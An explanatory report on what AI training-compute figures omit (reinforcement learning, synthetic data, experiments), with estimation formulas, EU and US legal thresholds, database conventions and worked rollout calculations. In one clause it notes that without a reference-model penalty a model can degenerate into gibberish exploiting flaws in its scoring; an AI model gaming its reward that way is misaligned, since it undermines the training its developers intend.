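# Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and experiments missing from AI training-compute comparisons

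## What a training-compute figure measures

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Analysts use it to compare models, particularly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own products or interfaces. Most published figures mainly cover pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. They tend to leave out reinforcement learning after pretraining, the generation of synthetic data (training text that a model writes or rewrites), and the experiments and unreleased models that contributed to a release.

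### Units and stages

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, counts a combined multiplication and addition as two FLOP and does not adjust for numerical precision, according to its methods page, *Estimation*. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers use for training, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 300 years for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

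A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and training adjusts the parameters slightly in response to each error. Several more stages follow. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has documented them in unusual detail for its Olmo 3 models.

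*Olmo 3* (2025), the laboratory's technical report, gives a training timeline for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024. Mid-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text, took about a day and a half. It consisted of two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, which the team then merged. Training on long documents took roughly one more day. Post-training took about the last nine days and had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. The second was preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The last was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, called rollouts, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training process uses the grades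 to update the model's parameters.

Much of the work falls outside that calendar. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which measures the energy use of the whole Olmo 3 project, lists about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer for data generation alone. The Olmo team used those hours to generate examples for fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and to filter out reinforcement-learning problems that the model already solved too reliably to learn from. The calendar also leaves out experiments such as searches for good settings, failed runs, and ablation runs, which change one element of a recipe to measure its effect. It does include some experimentation, since the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings.

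### Two ways to estimate it

When a developer does not publish a total, analysts have two standard ways to work one out. The parameter estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two FLOP per parameter, because the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only a fraction of its parameters, the formula uses the number of active parameters instead of the full count.

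Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying its 405 billion parameters by the number of tokens and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. The formula omits some of the computation used to relate distant tokens to each other, but for this model Erben and colleagues put the more detailed total at 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about 6% higher.

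The hardware estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to its database fields, uses Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B as an example. Training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which each have a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Estimating from the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens instead gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% more.

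The two methods do not always agree so closely. Across 23 models with enough published detail for both, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Utilisation is the uncertain term, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and values for language-model training range from 20% to 60%. Epoch AI allows an error of a factor of three in either direction, even for the most reliable class of entries in its database. An omission of 1% is negligible beside errors of that size. A large omission that fell mainly on one group of models would still matter, because averaging over many models partly cancels random errors but does not remove a one-sided error.

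The parameter estimate is incomplete because analysts usually enter the size of the pretraining corpus as the number of tokens. This omits the tokens from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the compute used to generate rollouts, which must be calculated separately. If a model wrote part of the corpus, the formula counts the compute used to train on those tokens but not the compute used to generate them. The estimate also omits experiments, which involve other models with their own parameter and token counts. Erben and colleagues recommend applying the formula to each training stage in turn, which requires a token count for every stage.

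The hardware estimate can cover any work on the chips, whatever the training method, as long as somebody enters the hours. In practice, the hours entered often cover only pretraining. Epoch AI defines its training-compute field as pretraining plus fine-tuning, but its worked note for Llama 2 70B uses pretraining hours for one estimate and pretraining tokens for the other. Figures for fine-tuning compute alone are rarely available. The database's separate column for it is filled in for 260 of its 3,731 models, compared with 1,429 for training compute. A blank in that column can also mean that the category does not apply, so these counts do not measure how often fine-tuning is missing.

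### Four boundaries

Two people who quote "the training compute" of a model may mean different quantities. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the common practice as counting the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that final run with the rest of a company's research and development compute: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that it never releases. These are two of four nested boundaries. Pretraining is the narrowest, all research and development compute is the widest, and the final training run and the European Union's legal measure fall in between.

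| Boundary | What it includes | Olmo 3 as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | The pretraining run of the released model | 1.05 million H100-hours (32B model) |
| Final training run | Pretraining, mid-training and post-training of the released model | 1.22 million H100-hours (32B reasoning model) |
| Cumulative training compute | The final training run plus other computation meant to raise the model's capabilities, such as generating non-public synthetic data | The above, plus whatever part of the 4.9 million hours of data generation the EU rules count |
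| Development compute | All computation on research and development, including experiments and unreleased models | 8.34 million H100-hours, plus the 4.9 million hours of data generation (whole model family) |

The Olmo 3 numbers come from Morrison and colleagues. The 1.22 million is the sum of their entries for the shared base model and the reasoning model's own post-training. The data-generation hours are listed separately because that work ran on AMD chips, which differ in speed from H100s, so adding the two kinds of hours would give a meaningless total.

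What a training-compute figure includes can matter far more than the formula used to calculate it. The uncounted ratio measures this as the compute left out of a figure divided by the compute included in it. For the 32B reasoning model, a figure that covers only pretraining has an uncounted ratio of about 0.16, because it leaves out the rest of the final training run. For the whole family, the final runs took 1.49 million H100-hours and experiments took another 6.85 million, so a figure that covers only the final runs has a ratio of 4.6, even without counting data generation.

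These ratios are in chip-hours and would probably be smaller in FLOP. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that update the parameters sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts. Denain and Wu argue that experiments also have lower utilisation than a final run, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs.

The right boundary depends on the purpose of the measure. Erben and colleagues would leave discarded experiments out of a measure of a model's capabilities, arguing that such work advances the field in general and does not enter any one model's parameters. This is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know what a given model can do. It is less suitable for someone who wants to know what it took to develop the model, or whether a laboratory with a tenth of the chips could have done the same. Experiments are also hard to divide among models,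 since one set of trials may inform several releases.

### Why analysts compare models by compute

Compute became the common measure because it predicts performance. Models trained with more compute get better at predicting text, along a curve regular enough to extrapolate, which researchers call a scaling law. For Llama 3, Meta trained small models, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and fitted a curve to the results. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the curve pointed to a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta then built. Meta also used the small runs, together with results from the older Llama 2 models, to forecast a benchmark score, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

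There are practical reasons as well. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, it tracks cost, and outsiders can estimate it without access to the model's inner workings. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) goes so far as to define a "frontier" model by its rank in training compute at release: it must be among the top ten. (Its field guide has the top five.)

Compute offers a common scale for comparing open-weight and closed models that does not depend on any one test, but the evidence for the two kinds of model differs. Anyone can read an open-weight model's parameter count from its files, and many developers of such models also publish the number of training tokens. For a closed model, an analyst may have only second-hand reports about the hardware, or may have to estimate compute from benchmark scores by fitting a curve of scores against compute for models with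 known compute, then reading off the compute that matches the closed model's score. Epoch AI uses this method when details are scarce and warns against using the results to study how benchmarks relate to compute, which would be circular. The method would also overestimate the pretraining compute of a model that gained its score through heavy reinforcement learning.

Until about 2024, pretraining compute was a reasonable approximation of the compute used in the whole final training run. For Llama 3, for example, Meta kept post-training simple and avoided more complex reinforcement-learning algorithms, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. Erben and colleagues estimated the compute for supervised fine-tuning of the 405-billion-parameter model. They assumed examples of 1,000 tokens, so each example takes 6 × 405 billion × 1,000, or 2.43 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Meta reported about 9,000 training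 steps. They had to guess the number of examples per step and used 16,000, based on the 16 million tokens per step in Meta's pretraining. Multiplying these figures gives 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used in pretraining.

The number of examples per step is an uncertain guess, and Meta put the model through several rounds of fine-tuning and preference optimisation, so the true share may well be higher. Five rounds of this size would still come to less than 5%. The estimate also excludes the compute used to generate candidate answers, from which Meta kept the best as training examples. Preference optimisation itself took very little compute. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Tülu 3 405B, the Allen Institute's own post-trained version of the Llama model. That is five orders of magnitude less than the training compute of the original.

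Experiments used a large share of compute even when pipelines centred on pretraining. In an earlier study of such a pipeline, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, Morrison and other colleagues had already found that development used about as much compute as the final runs. A pretraining figure from that period was therefore a fair measure of the compute in a model's final training run, but not of the total its developer used.

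Later reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning. OpenAI introduced o1, a closed reasoning model, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with open weights in January 2025. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took around 20% of R1's compute budget, and they admit that a year earlier they would probably not have expected such a shift. At a 20% share, the uncounted ratio for a pretraining figure is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for Llama 3's fine-tuning.

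A larger omission does not by itself distort a comparison. If C is the published figure for a model and u its uncounted ratio, the full amount is C × (1 + u), and the gap between a closed and an open-weight model becomes:

full gap = (C closed ÷ C open) × (1 + u closed) ÷ (1 + u open)

Suppose the published training-compute figure for a closed model is ten times the figure for an open-weight model. If each figure leaves out a fifth as much compute as it includes, the ratio between the totals is still ten. If the closed model's figure leaves out as much as it includes, while the open-weight model's leaves out a fifth as much, the ratio rises to almost 17. With the two reversed, it falls to six. These values are only illustrations. Whether the missing share differs between open-weight and closed models, and by how much, is an open question.

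## Which compute the rules count and what developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to training compute, and an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains what to include. Under the guidelines, developers should count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating some synthetic data, but they may leave out most experiments. The resulting figures go to regulators, so anyone else who compares open-weight with closed models still relies on voluntary disclosure and on databases with their own conventions.

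### What the European Commission counts

Under the guidelines, which date from 18 July 2025, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer then takes on further duties, such as evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against cyberattack. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. However, the European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation of the Act, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

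The annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. To determine whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, a developer must use a broader measure, cumulative training compute. Suppose a training run took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating private synthetic data for it took another 3 × 10²⁴. The narrow figure is 8 × 10²⁴, but the cumulative figure is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which puts the model over the systemic-risk threshold.

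The cumulative measure comes from recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. It covers computation for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If a developer merges several models or starts from existing parameters, the compute that went into those parameters counts too.

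A developer that trains on synthetic data must count the forward passes (the computation a model performs to produce output) used to generate that data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes the compute for data that was generated and then discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to arrive at the ten.

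Discarded samples can account for most of the compute. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes six. Suppose that a model generates the 100 samples, all of equal length, and that a model of the same size trains once on the ten that are kept. Per parameter and per token of sample length, training takes 10 × 6 = 60 FLOP, generating the ten samples takes 20, and generating all 100 takes 200. A developer that counted only the ten would report 80 FLOP, compared with 260 under the Commission's rule.

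The European Commission also lists work that developers need not count, and notes that the list may change as the technology does:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data;
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), if they serve only to diagnose the model;
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory projects or failed experiments in generating data;
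- training the parent model in distillation, a method in which one model learns from the outputs of another;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

Reinforcement learning does not appear by name in this part of the annex, but its parameter updates plainly count. Rollouts should count too, since they are private text that a model generates for its own training, and a batch of attempts with a few successes closely resembles the 100 samples. Whether running a reward model counts is less clear. The exemption covers training such a model, but the updates depend on its grades, so the compute used to produce those grades probably counts under the general rule.

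These rules treat some open models differently from closed ones. The Allen Institute publishes the training data for Olmo 3, so the rules would exclude much of the computation it used to generate data. A company that did the same work but kept the data private would have to count that computation. An open-weight model can still be treated like a closed one, because its developer can release the parameters without the data.

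The exemption for parent models favours developers with large unreleased models. If a company trains a very large model and then distils it into a smaller product, the product's figure includes the compute used to generate any private training data but not the compute used to train the larger model. The exemption for research excludes even more. Olmo 3's experiments used far more chip-hours than its final runs, and most of the experiments' chip-hours would probably not count.

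Developers may use either the parameter estimate or the hardware estimate, as long as they document their assumptions and the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true value is 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Errors can compound when two models are compared. If a closed model's reported compute is ten times that of an open-weight model, and each figure is off by up to 30%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 5.4 to 18.6. The 30% margin is still far tighter than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its most reliable entries.

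### A narrower rule for synthetic data

Erben and colleagues, whose study the Commission's Joint Research Centre published, also favour counting computation by default. In doubtful cases, they propose counting a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state.

For the second question, the study's test case is AlphaGo Zero, a reinforcement learning program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search through possible continuations, then about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on the result. Counting only the training step would give an uncounted ratio of 540. Erben and colleagues include the search because the resulting positions suited the program at that stage and would be much less useful for training another program.

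Most synthetic text fails both questions, because a developer can generate it once and use it to train any number of models. The study's guidance would count the main model's training on such text, but not the compute used to generate the text or to train the model that wrote it. One argument for this is that a company that makes its own data ends up with the same training set as a company that buys that data, and Erben and colleagues want the measure to treat them equally. They regard better data as an efficiency gain, like a better algorithm.

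| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates in any training stage | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Count under the general rule, though the annex does not name them | Count, because they depend on the model's current state |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Does not count |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count if it is reusable |
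| Training a separate model to generate data | Does not count if it is the parent in distillation | Does not count |
| Failed experiments | Do not count if only people learned from them | Do not count |

The word "reusable" is hard to apply. For Tülu 3's preference optimisation, the Allen Institute collected answers from other models and from the model it was about to train, then had another model rate them. Erben and colleagues class all the answers and ratings as reusable, and only the probabilities that the models assign to those answers as non-reusable. Yet the model's own answers reflect its state at the time, just as rollouts do. Similar work can therefore count or not, depending on whether the model writes its answers once before training or keeps writing new ones during training.

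Under the study's proposal, developers would also not have to track techniques in detail if together they used less than 20% of total training compute, although a regulator could still ask for them. The 20% limit is based on measurement error. The parameter and hardware estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and Erben and colleagues would have developers report both and take the geometric mean. That mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each estimate, which they round up to 20%. The Commission's annex has no such allowance and requires only one estimate.

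Erben and colleagues point out that omitting 20% of total compute hardly matters for a threshold that regulators set in powers of ten. It matters more when comparing models. When a closed model's published compute is ten times an open-weight model's, the real ratio is 12.5 if only the closed model's figure omits 20%, and eight if only the open-weight model's figure does. The 20% allowance is also about large enough to leave out all of DeepSeek R1's post-training compute.

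### Whether developers can trace synthetic-data compute

Before the guidelines were final, industry objected to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register that names no author, asked the Commission to drop the requirement. The submission argued that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection to the data in the final training set, because developers are unlikely to keep all of a synthetic dataset after selection. It also said that it is "technically infeasible to isolate" the compute behind the synthetic portions of a dataset.

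The European Commission's rule on discarded samples largely resolves the complaint about feasibility, because a developer needs only the total compute for each generation job. It can work this out from the number of chips, the hours they ran and their utilisation. If it had to count only the surviving samples, it would need to trace each one back to the job that generated it. The 30% margin leaves some room for imperfect records. The Olmo 3 team logged chip-hours for data generation, which shows that a laboratory can record this work separately, at least when it runs on a different machine from the main training.

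There is also a tension within *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, which elsewhere recommends compute over data volume as a regulatory measure, arguing that it is practical and easy to track. The paper also notes that developers will have to track training compute anyway to work out energy use. Its writers could reply that one large training run is easier to follow than thousands of small generation jobs, but that would be an argument about the effort involved, not about whether tracking those jobs is technically possible.

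Some cases remain difficult. The annex has no exception for private synthetic data that a developer buys, and the seller may not reveal which model it used or how many samples it discarded. A developer that generates data through another company's closed model has the same problem, because it does not know the model's parameter count. A dataset may also serve several models, and the annex has no method for dividing the compute used to generate it among them. If each model's figure includes all of that compute, each figure may follow the rules, but their sum will exceed the compute the developer used.

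The objection about relevance is stronger. The Commission's reasoning fits a developer that picks the best ten answers out of 100, since the ten are good partly because there were 90 to reject. It fits less well when a filter removes duplicates or off-topic text, which add nothing to the quality of what remains. The exemption for failed experiments also creates an awkward boundary, because rejected samples count if they belong to a dataset the developer used, but not if the developer abandoned the whole dataset as a failed experiment. The developer has to decide where one dataset ends and the next begins, and that decision could change the compute total considerably when the acceptance rate is low.

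### Definitions in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. SB 53 is more explicit than the European annex about reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention synthetic data or experiments. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as SB 53. The version the state legislature first passed, in June 2025, also required a compute cost above $100 million.

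Whether a model crosses a legal threshold can therefore depend on which compute the jurisdiction counts, as well as on the size of the threshold. The EU counts compute used for private data generation, while California's definition does not clearly require developers to include it.

### How Epoch AI's database records compute

Most public comparisons depend on databases, which have looser conventions. In Epoch AI's field guide, the training-compute total covers pretraining and fine-tuning, including the compute used to train any existing base model that a developer builds on. According to Epoch AI's estimation notes, its staff classify training as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way or if it clearly uses a pretrained model in a separate phase. Reinforcement learning could therefore end up in the total, in the fine-tuning column or in neither, depending on how the developer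 describes it and whether it publishes enough to calculate a figure.

Epoch AI defines training time to include every phase, explicitly naming post-training and reinforcement learning, but to exclude time spent on an earlier base model. A single record can thus combine compute that includes the base model with a training time that does not. The guide reports a training time for 558 of 3,731 models, or 15%.

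Epoch AI has since added columns to its database for some of the missing compute. DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, has a copy of the database from 19 March 2026 with a column for post-training compute. According to DataHub's description, this covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, among other things. The column appears in the file of all models and in the smaller file of frontier models, but not in the files of notable and large-scale models. The frontier file also has a column for the compute used to generate synthetic data or to distil one model into another. None of the four files has a column for compute used in experiments.

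Epoch AI's field guide gives the number of models with an entry in each field it describes, but it leaves out both of the newer columns. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, whose last entry is from July 2025, doesn't mention them either. Without a definition, users cannot tell whether the training total already includes the post-training figure. Adding the two could therefore count the same compute twice for some models but not for others.

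What counts as training compute can change which of two models ranks higher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* uses the term to mean compute for the final training run. By that measure, OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. If compute for experiments is included, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely used more.

For many closed models, the database cannot include a precise compute figure of any kind. To list models that may have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores at least as high as the lowest among three models known to have exceeded it (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). The developers of several models it found had published too little for a direct estimate.

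### What developers disclose

Regulators can obtain better figures than the public. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep documentation for the companies that build on their models and, on request, for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* reports that, under the EU's draft code of practice, only the authorities receive compute figures, which it describes as potentially highly sensitive. A company that modifies another developer's model may therefore not know how much compute went into the original.

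The European Commission says that developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty, unless the model poses systemic risk. Besides making the parameters downloadable, the developer must use a licence that meets the Commission's conditions, not monetise the model, and publish information about its architecture and use. Developers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A regulator may therefore have no more information than the public has about smaller open-source models and many older models, whether open-source or not.

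The broadest survey of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each specific piece of information that a company adequately disclosed. Nine indicators concern compute, including energy use and hardware. One covers the compute used in the final training run, and another covers the compute used to build the model, including experiments. This edition distinguishes development from the final run more clearly than earlier ones. A point on either indicator shows that a company disclosed a figure, but not how large the figure was.

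Disclosure has become worse. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and the set of companies. Wan and colleagues place training compute among the most opaque topics, along with training data and the use and impact of models after release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as systemically opaque about these topics.

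In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its flagship model, but in 2025 it disclosed no training compute. Its total score still more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, so this case shows more clearly than the fall in the average that a company can become more open overall while it stops publishing the figure needed to compare compute.

Open-weight developers score higher on average than closed ones, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The Index classifies each company by its flagship model, which gives five open-weight developers and eight closed ones. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81 points, while Wan and colleagues give an average of 30 for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which they count among the most influential open developers. These figures imply an average of about 50 for the five open-weight developers and about 35 for the eight closed ones. DeepSeek, Meta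 and Alibaba, whose models are most often compared with the leading closed models, therefore score slightly lower on average than the closed developers.

Part of the difference reflects how much effort companies put into the survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports, so the researchers collected public information about them, as they did for Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Most of the 100 indicators concern matters such as usage policies, risk and distribution, so the low scores do not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes less technical detail than a closed rival with a similar total.

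The contrast is sharper for the information that goes into a parameter estimate. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size. All six are in the closed group. No open-weight developer scored zero there, and an open-weight model's files reveal its size in any case.

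That advantage does not extend to the rest of the training process. No one can tell from downloaded parameters how many rollouts a developer generated, how much synthetic text it discarded or how many experiments it ran. These details have to come from technical reports, which developers do not always publish, even for open-weight models. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published none for Llama 4. Figures for research and development as a whole are rarer, but companies sometimes disclose spending for financial reasons. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai did so when they prepared to go public.

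## How to calculate the compute of reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Outsiders can estimate the compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data much as they do for pretraining, from the numbers of parameters and tokens. They also have to count the tokens a model generates separately from the tokens it trains on, because generating a token takes only about a third as much arithmetic as training on it.

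### Cost per token

A forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters, and a backward pass takes about 4N. Pretraining uses both, which gives the 6N in the pretraining formula. Generating a token takes only about 2N FLOP, because generation doesn't update the parameters and so needs no backward pass. The model also stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process them again for each new token.

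Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, needed to compare reinforcement learning with ordinary training at equal compute. They counted three costs for each token of a rollout:

- 2N to generate it;
- 2N to run a reference model on it, a step that some developers skip;
- 6N to update the parameters.

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Training penalises the new model if its probabilities move too far from those of the copy. Without this penalty, the model can degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the scoring, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025). The copy never changes, so it needs only a forward pass. Erben and colleagues also count only a forward pass for the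 reference model in their estimate for Tülu 3 405B.

Reinforcement learning takes a total of 8N per token without a reference model and 10N with one, or 1.33 to 1.67 times the compute of a pretraining token. These figures are close enough that the compute of a reinforcement-learning run depends mainly on its number of tokens.

A common shortcut multiplies the number of passes a model makes over the data by the compute for a full pass, forward and backward. This works for pretraining, where every forward pass has a backward pass. In reinforcement learning with a reference model, each token goes through three forward passes and only one backward pass. Counting all three as full passes, at 6N each, gives 18N, which is 1.8 times the actual compute. The overestimate approaches a factor of three as generation takes up more of the total. Counting only the tokens in the update misses 25% of the compute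 without a reference model, or 40% with one.

### One step of group-based reinforcement learning

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts (rollouts) at the same problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each step starts with 1,024 arithmetic problems, and the model writes six rollouts for each, or 6,144 in all. A problem and its answer can together take up to 2,048 tokens, so one step can involve up to 12.6 million tokens.

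A scorer then grades every attempt. The arithmetic problems have known answers, so a simple program can do this with very little compute. Next, the training process subtracts the average score of the six attempts from each attempt's score. If two attempts are correct and score one point each, and the other four score zero, the average is one-third, so the correct attempts end up with two-thirds and the others with minus one-third. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and the tokens of the others less probable.

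Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually train a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt will score. If the critic is as large as the model, it adds about 2N per token for its predictions and 6N for its updates, which raises the total from 10N to 18N. GRPO avoids this extra compute by using the group average instead of a critic.

If all six attempts get the same score, subtracting the average leaves each with zero, and the model learns nothing from the scores. Many developers therefore drop such groups and generate others to fill the batch. Generating the dropped rollouts still takes 2N FLOP per token, even though the update doesn't use them. If developers keep a share k of the generated tokens, generation takes 2N ÷ k FLOP for each token the model trains on. That is 4N if they keep half and 20N, more than three times the compute of the update,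 if they keep a tenth.

A developer can also filter problems before training by removing those the model already solves every time, as the Olmo 3 team did. This makes the later rollouts more useful, but identifying those problems also takes rollouts, which an estimate based on the number of training steps leaves out.

### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, which took 6 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One of their reinforcement-learning runs lasted 100 steps. At the maximum length, its token count was:

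100 steps × 1,024 problems × 6 rollouts × 2,048 tokens ≈ 1.26 billion tokens

The run used a reference model, so each token took 10N, or 10⁹ FLOP. The whole run took about 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 21% of the pretraining compute. Generation and the reference model each took 0.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the updates took 0.75 × 10¹⁸.

The table shows how the total depends on the training method. The second row is the actual experiment, and the last two add hypothetical features. In every row the model trains on the same 1.26 billion tokens.

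| Method | FLOP per trained token | Total FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts and updates only | 8N | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 17% |
| With a reference model | 10N | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 21% |
| Also dropping half of all rollouts before the reference pass | 12N | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 25% |
| Also grading every rollout with a reward model of the same size | 16N | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 34% |

An analyst who knew the number of steps, the batch size and the rollout length could still be wrong by a factor of two, and here the rollout length is just as uncertain. The 2,048 tokens are an upper limit, and if the average rollout was half that long, the run took about 10% of the pretraining compute. Reasoning models also tend to write longer answers as training goes on, so using a length measured early in a run would make the estimate too low.

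The size of the model does not affect the percentages, because the same N appears in both calculations. With a reference model and no filtering:

reinforcement learning ÷ pretraining = 1.67 × (rollout tokens ÷ pretraining tokens)

The ratio can therefore vary greatly with the number of steps. The longest run that Zhang and colleagues list has 954 steps and about 12 billion rollout tokens, and uses twice as much compute as pretraining.

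Such ratios are much harder to reach for large models because developers pretrain them on far more text. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. For reinforcement learning to use 21% as much compute as pretraining, the model would need about 2 trillion rollout tokens, or around 200 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each.

### Reward models, tools and long contexts

Programs can check arithmetic, but many tasks need a reward model to grade the output. A reward model with R parameters uses about 2R FLOP for each token it reads. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored each step of its reasoning. Generating a token took about 6 billion FLOP, and grading it took about 14 billion. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a grade uses about another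 2R FLOP for each token it writes.

Training the reward model also takes compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that a laboratory might generate millions of answers to train it.

Tools add tokens that the model reads but does not write. When a model learns to use a search engine or run code, the results go into its context, the text it reads to write the next token. Processing these results takes 2N per token during the rollout. The update also processes them, because the model's later tokens depend on them. If tools return three tokens for every one the model writes, an estimate that counts only the tokens the model writes would be too low by a factor of four.

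Compute also depends on whether the software that serves the model stores earlier results. Suppose a task has 20 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens. If the software stores earlier results, the model processes 20,000 tokens during the rollout. If it starts from the beginning at every turn, the model processes 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens. The time that chips spend waiting for a web page or a test program adds no FLOP, although the developer still pays for it.

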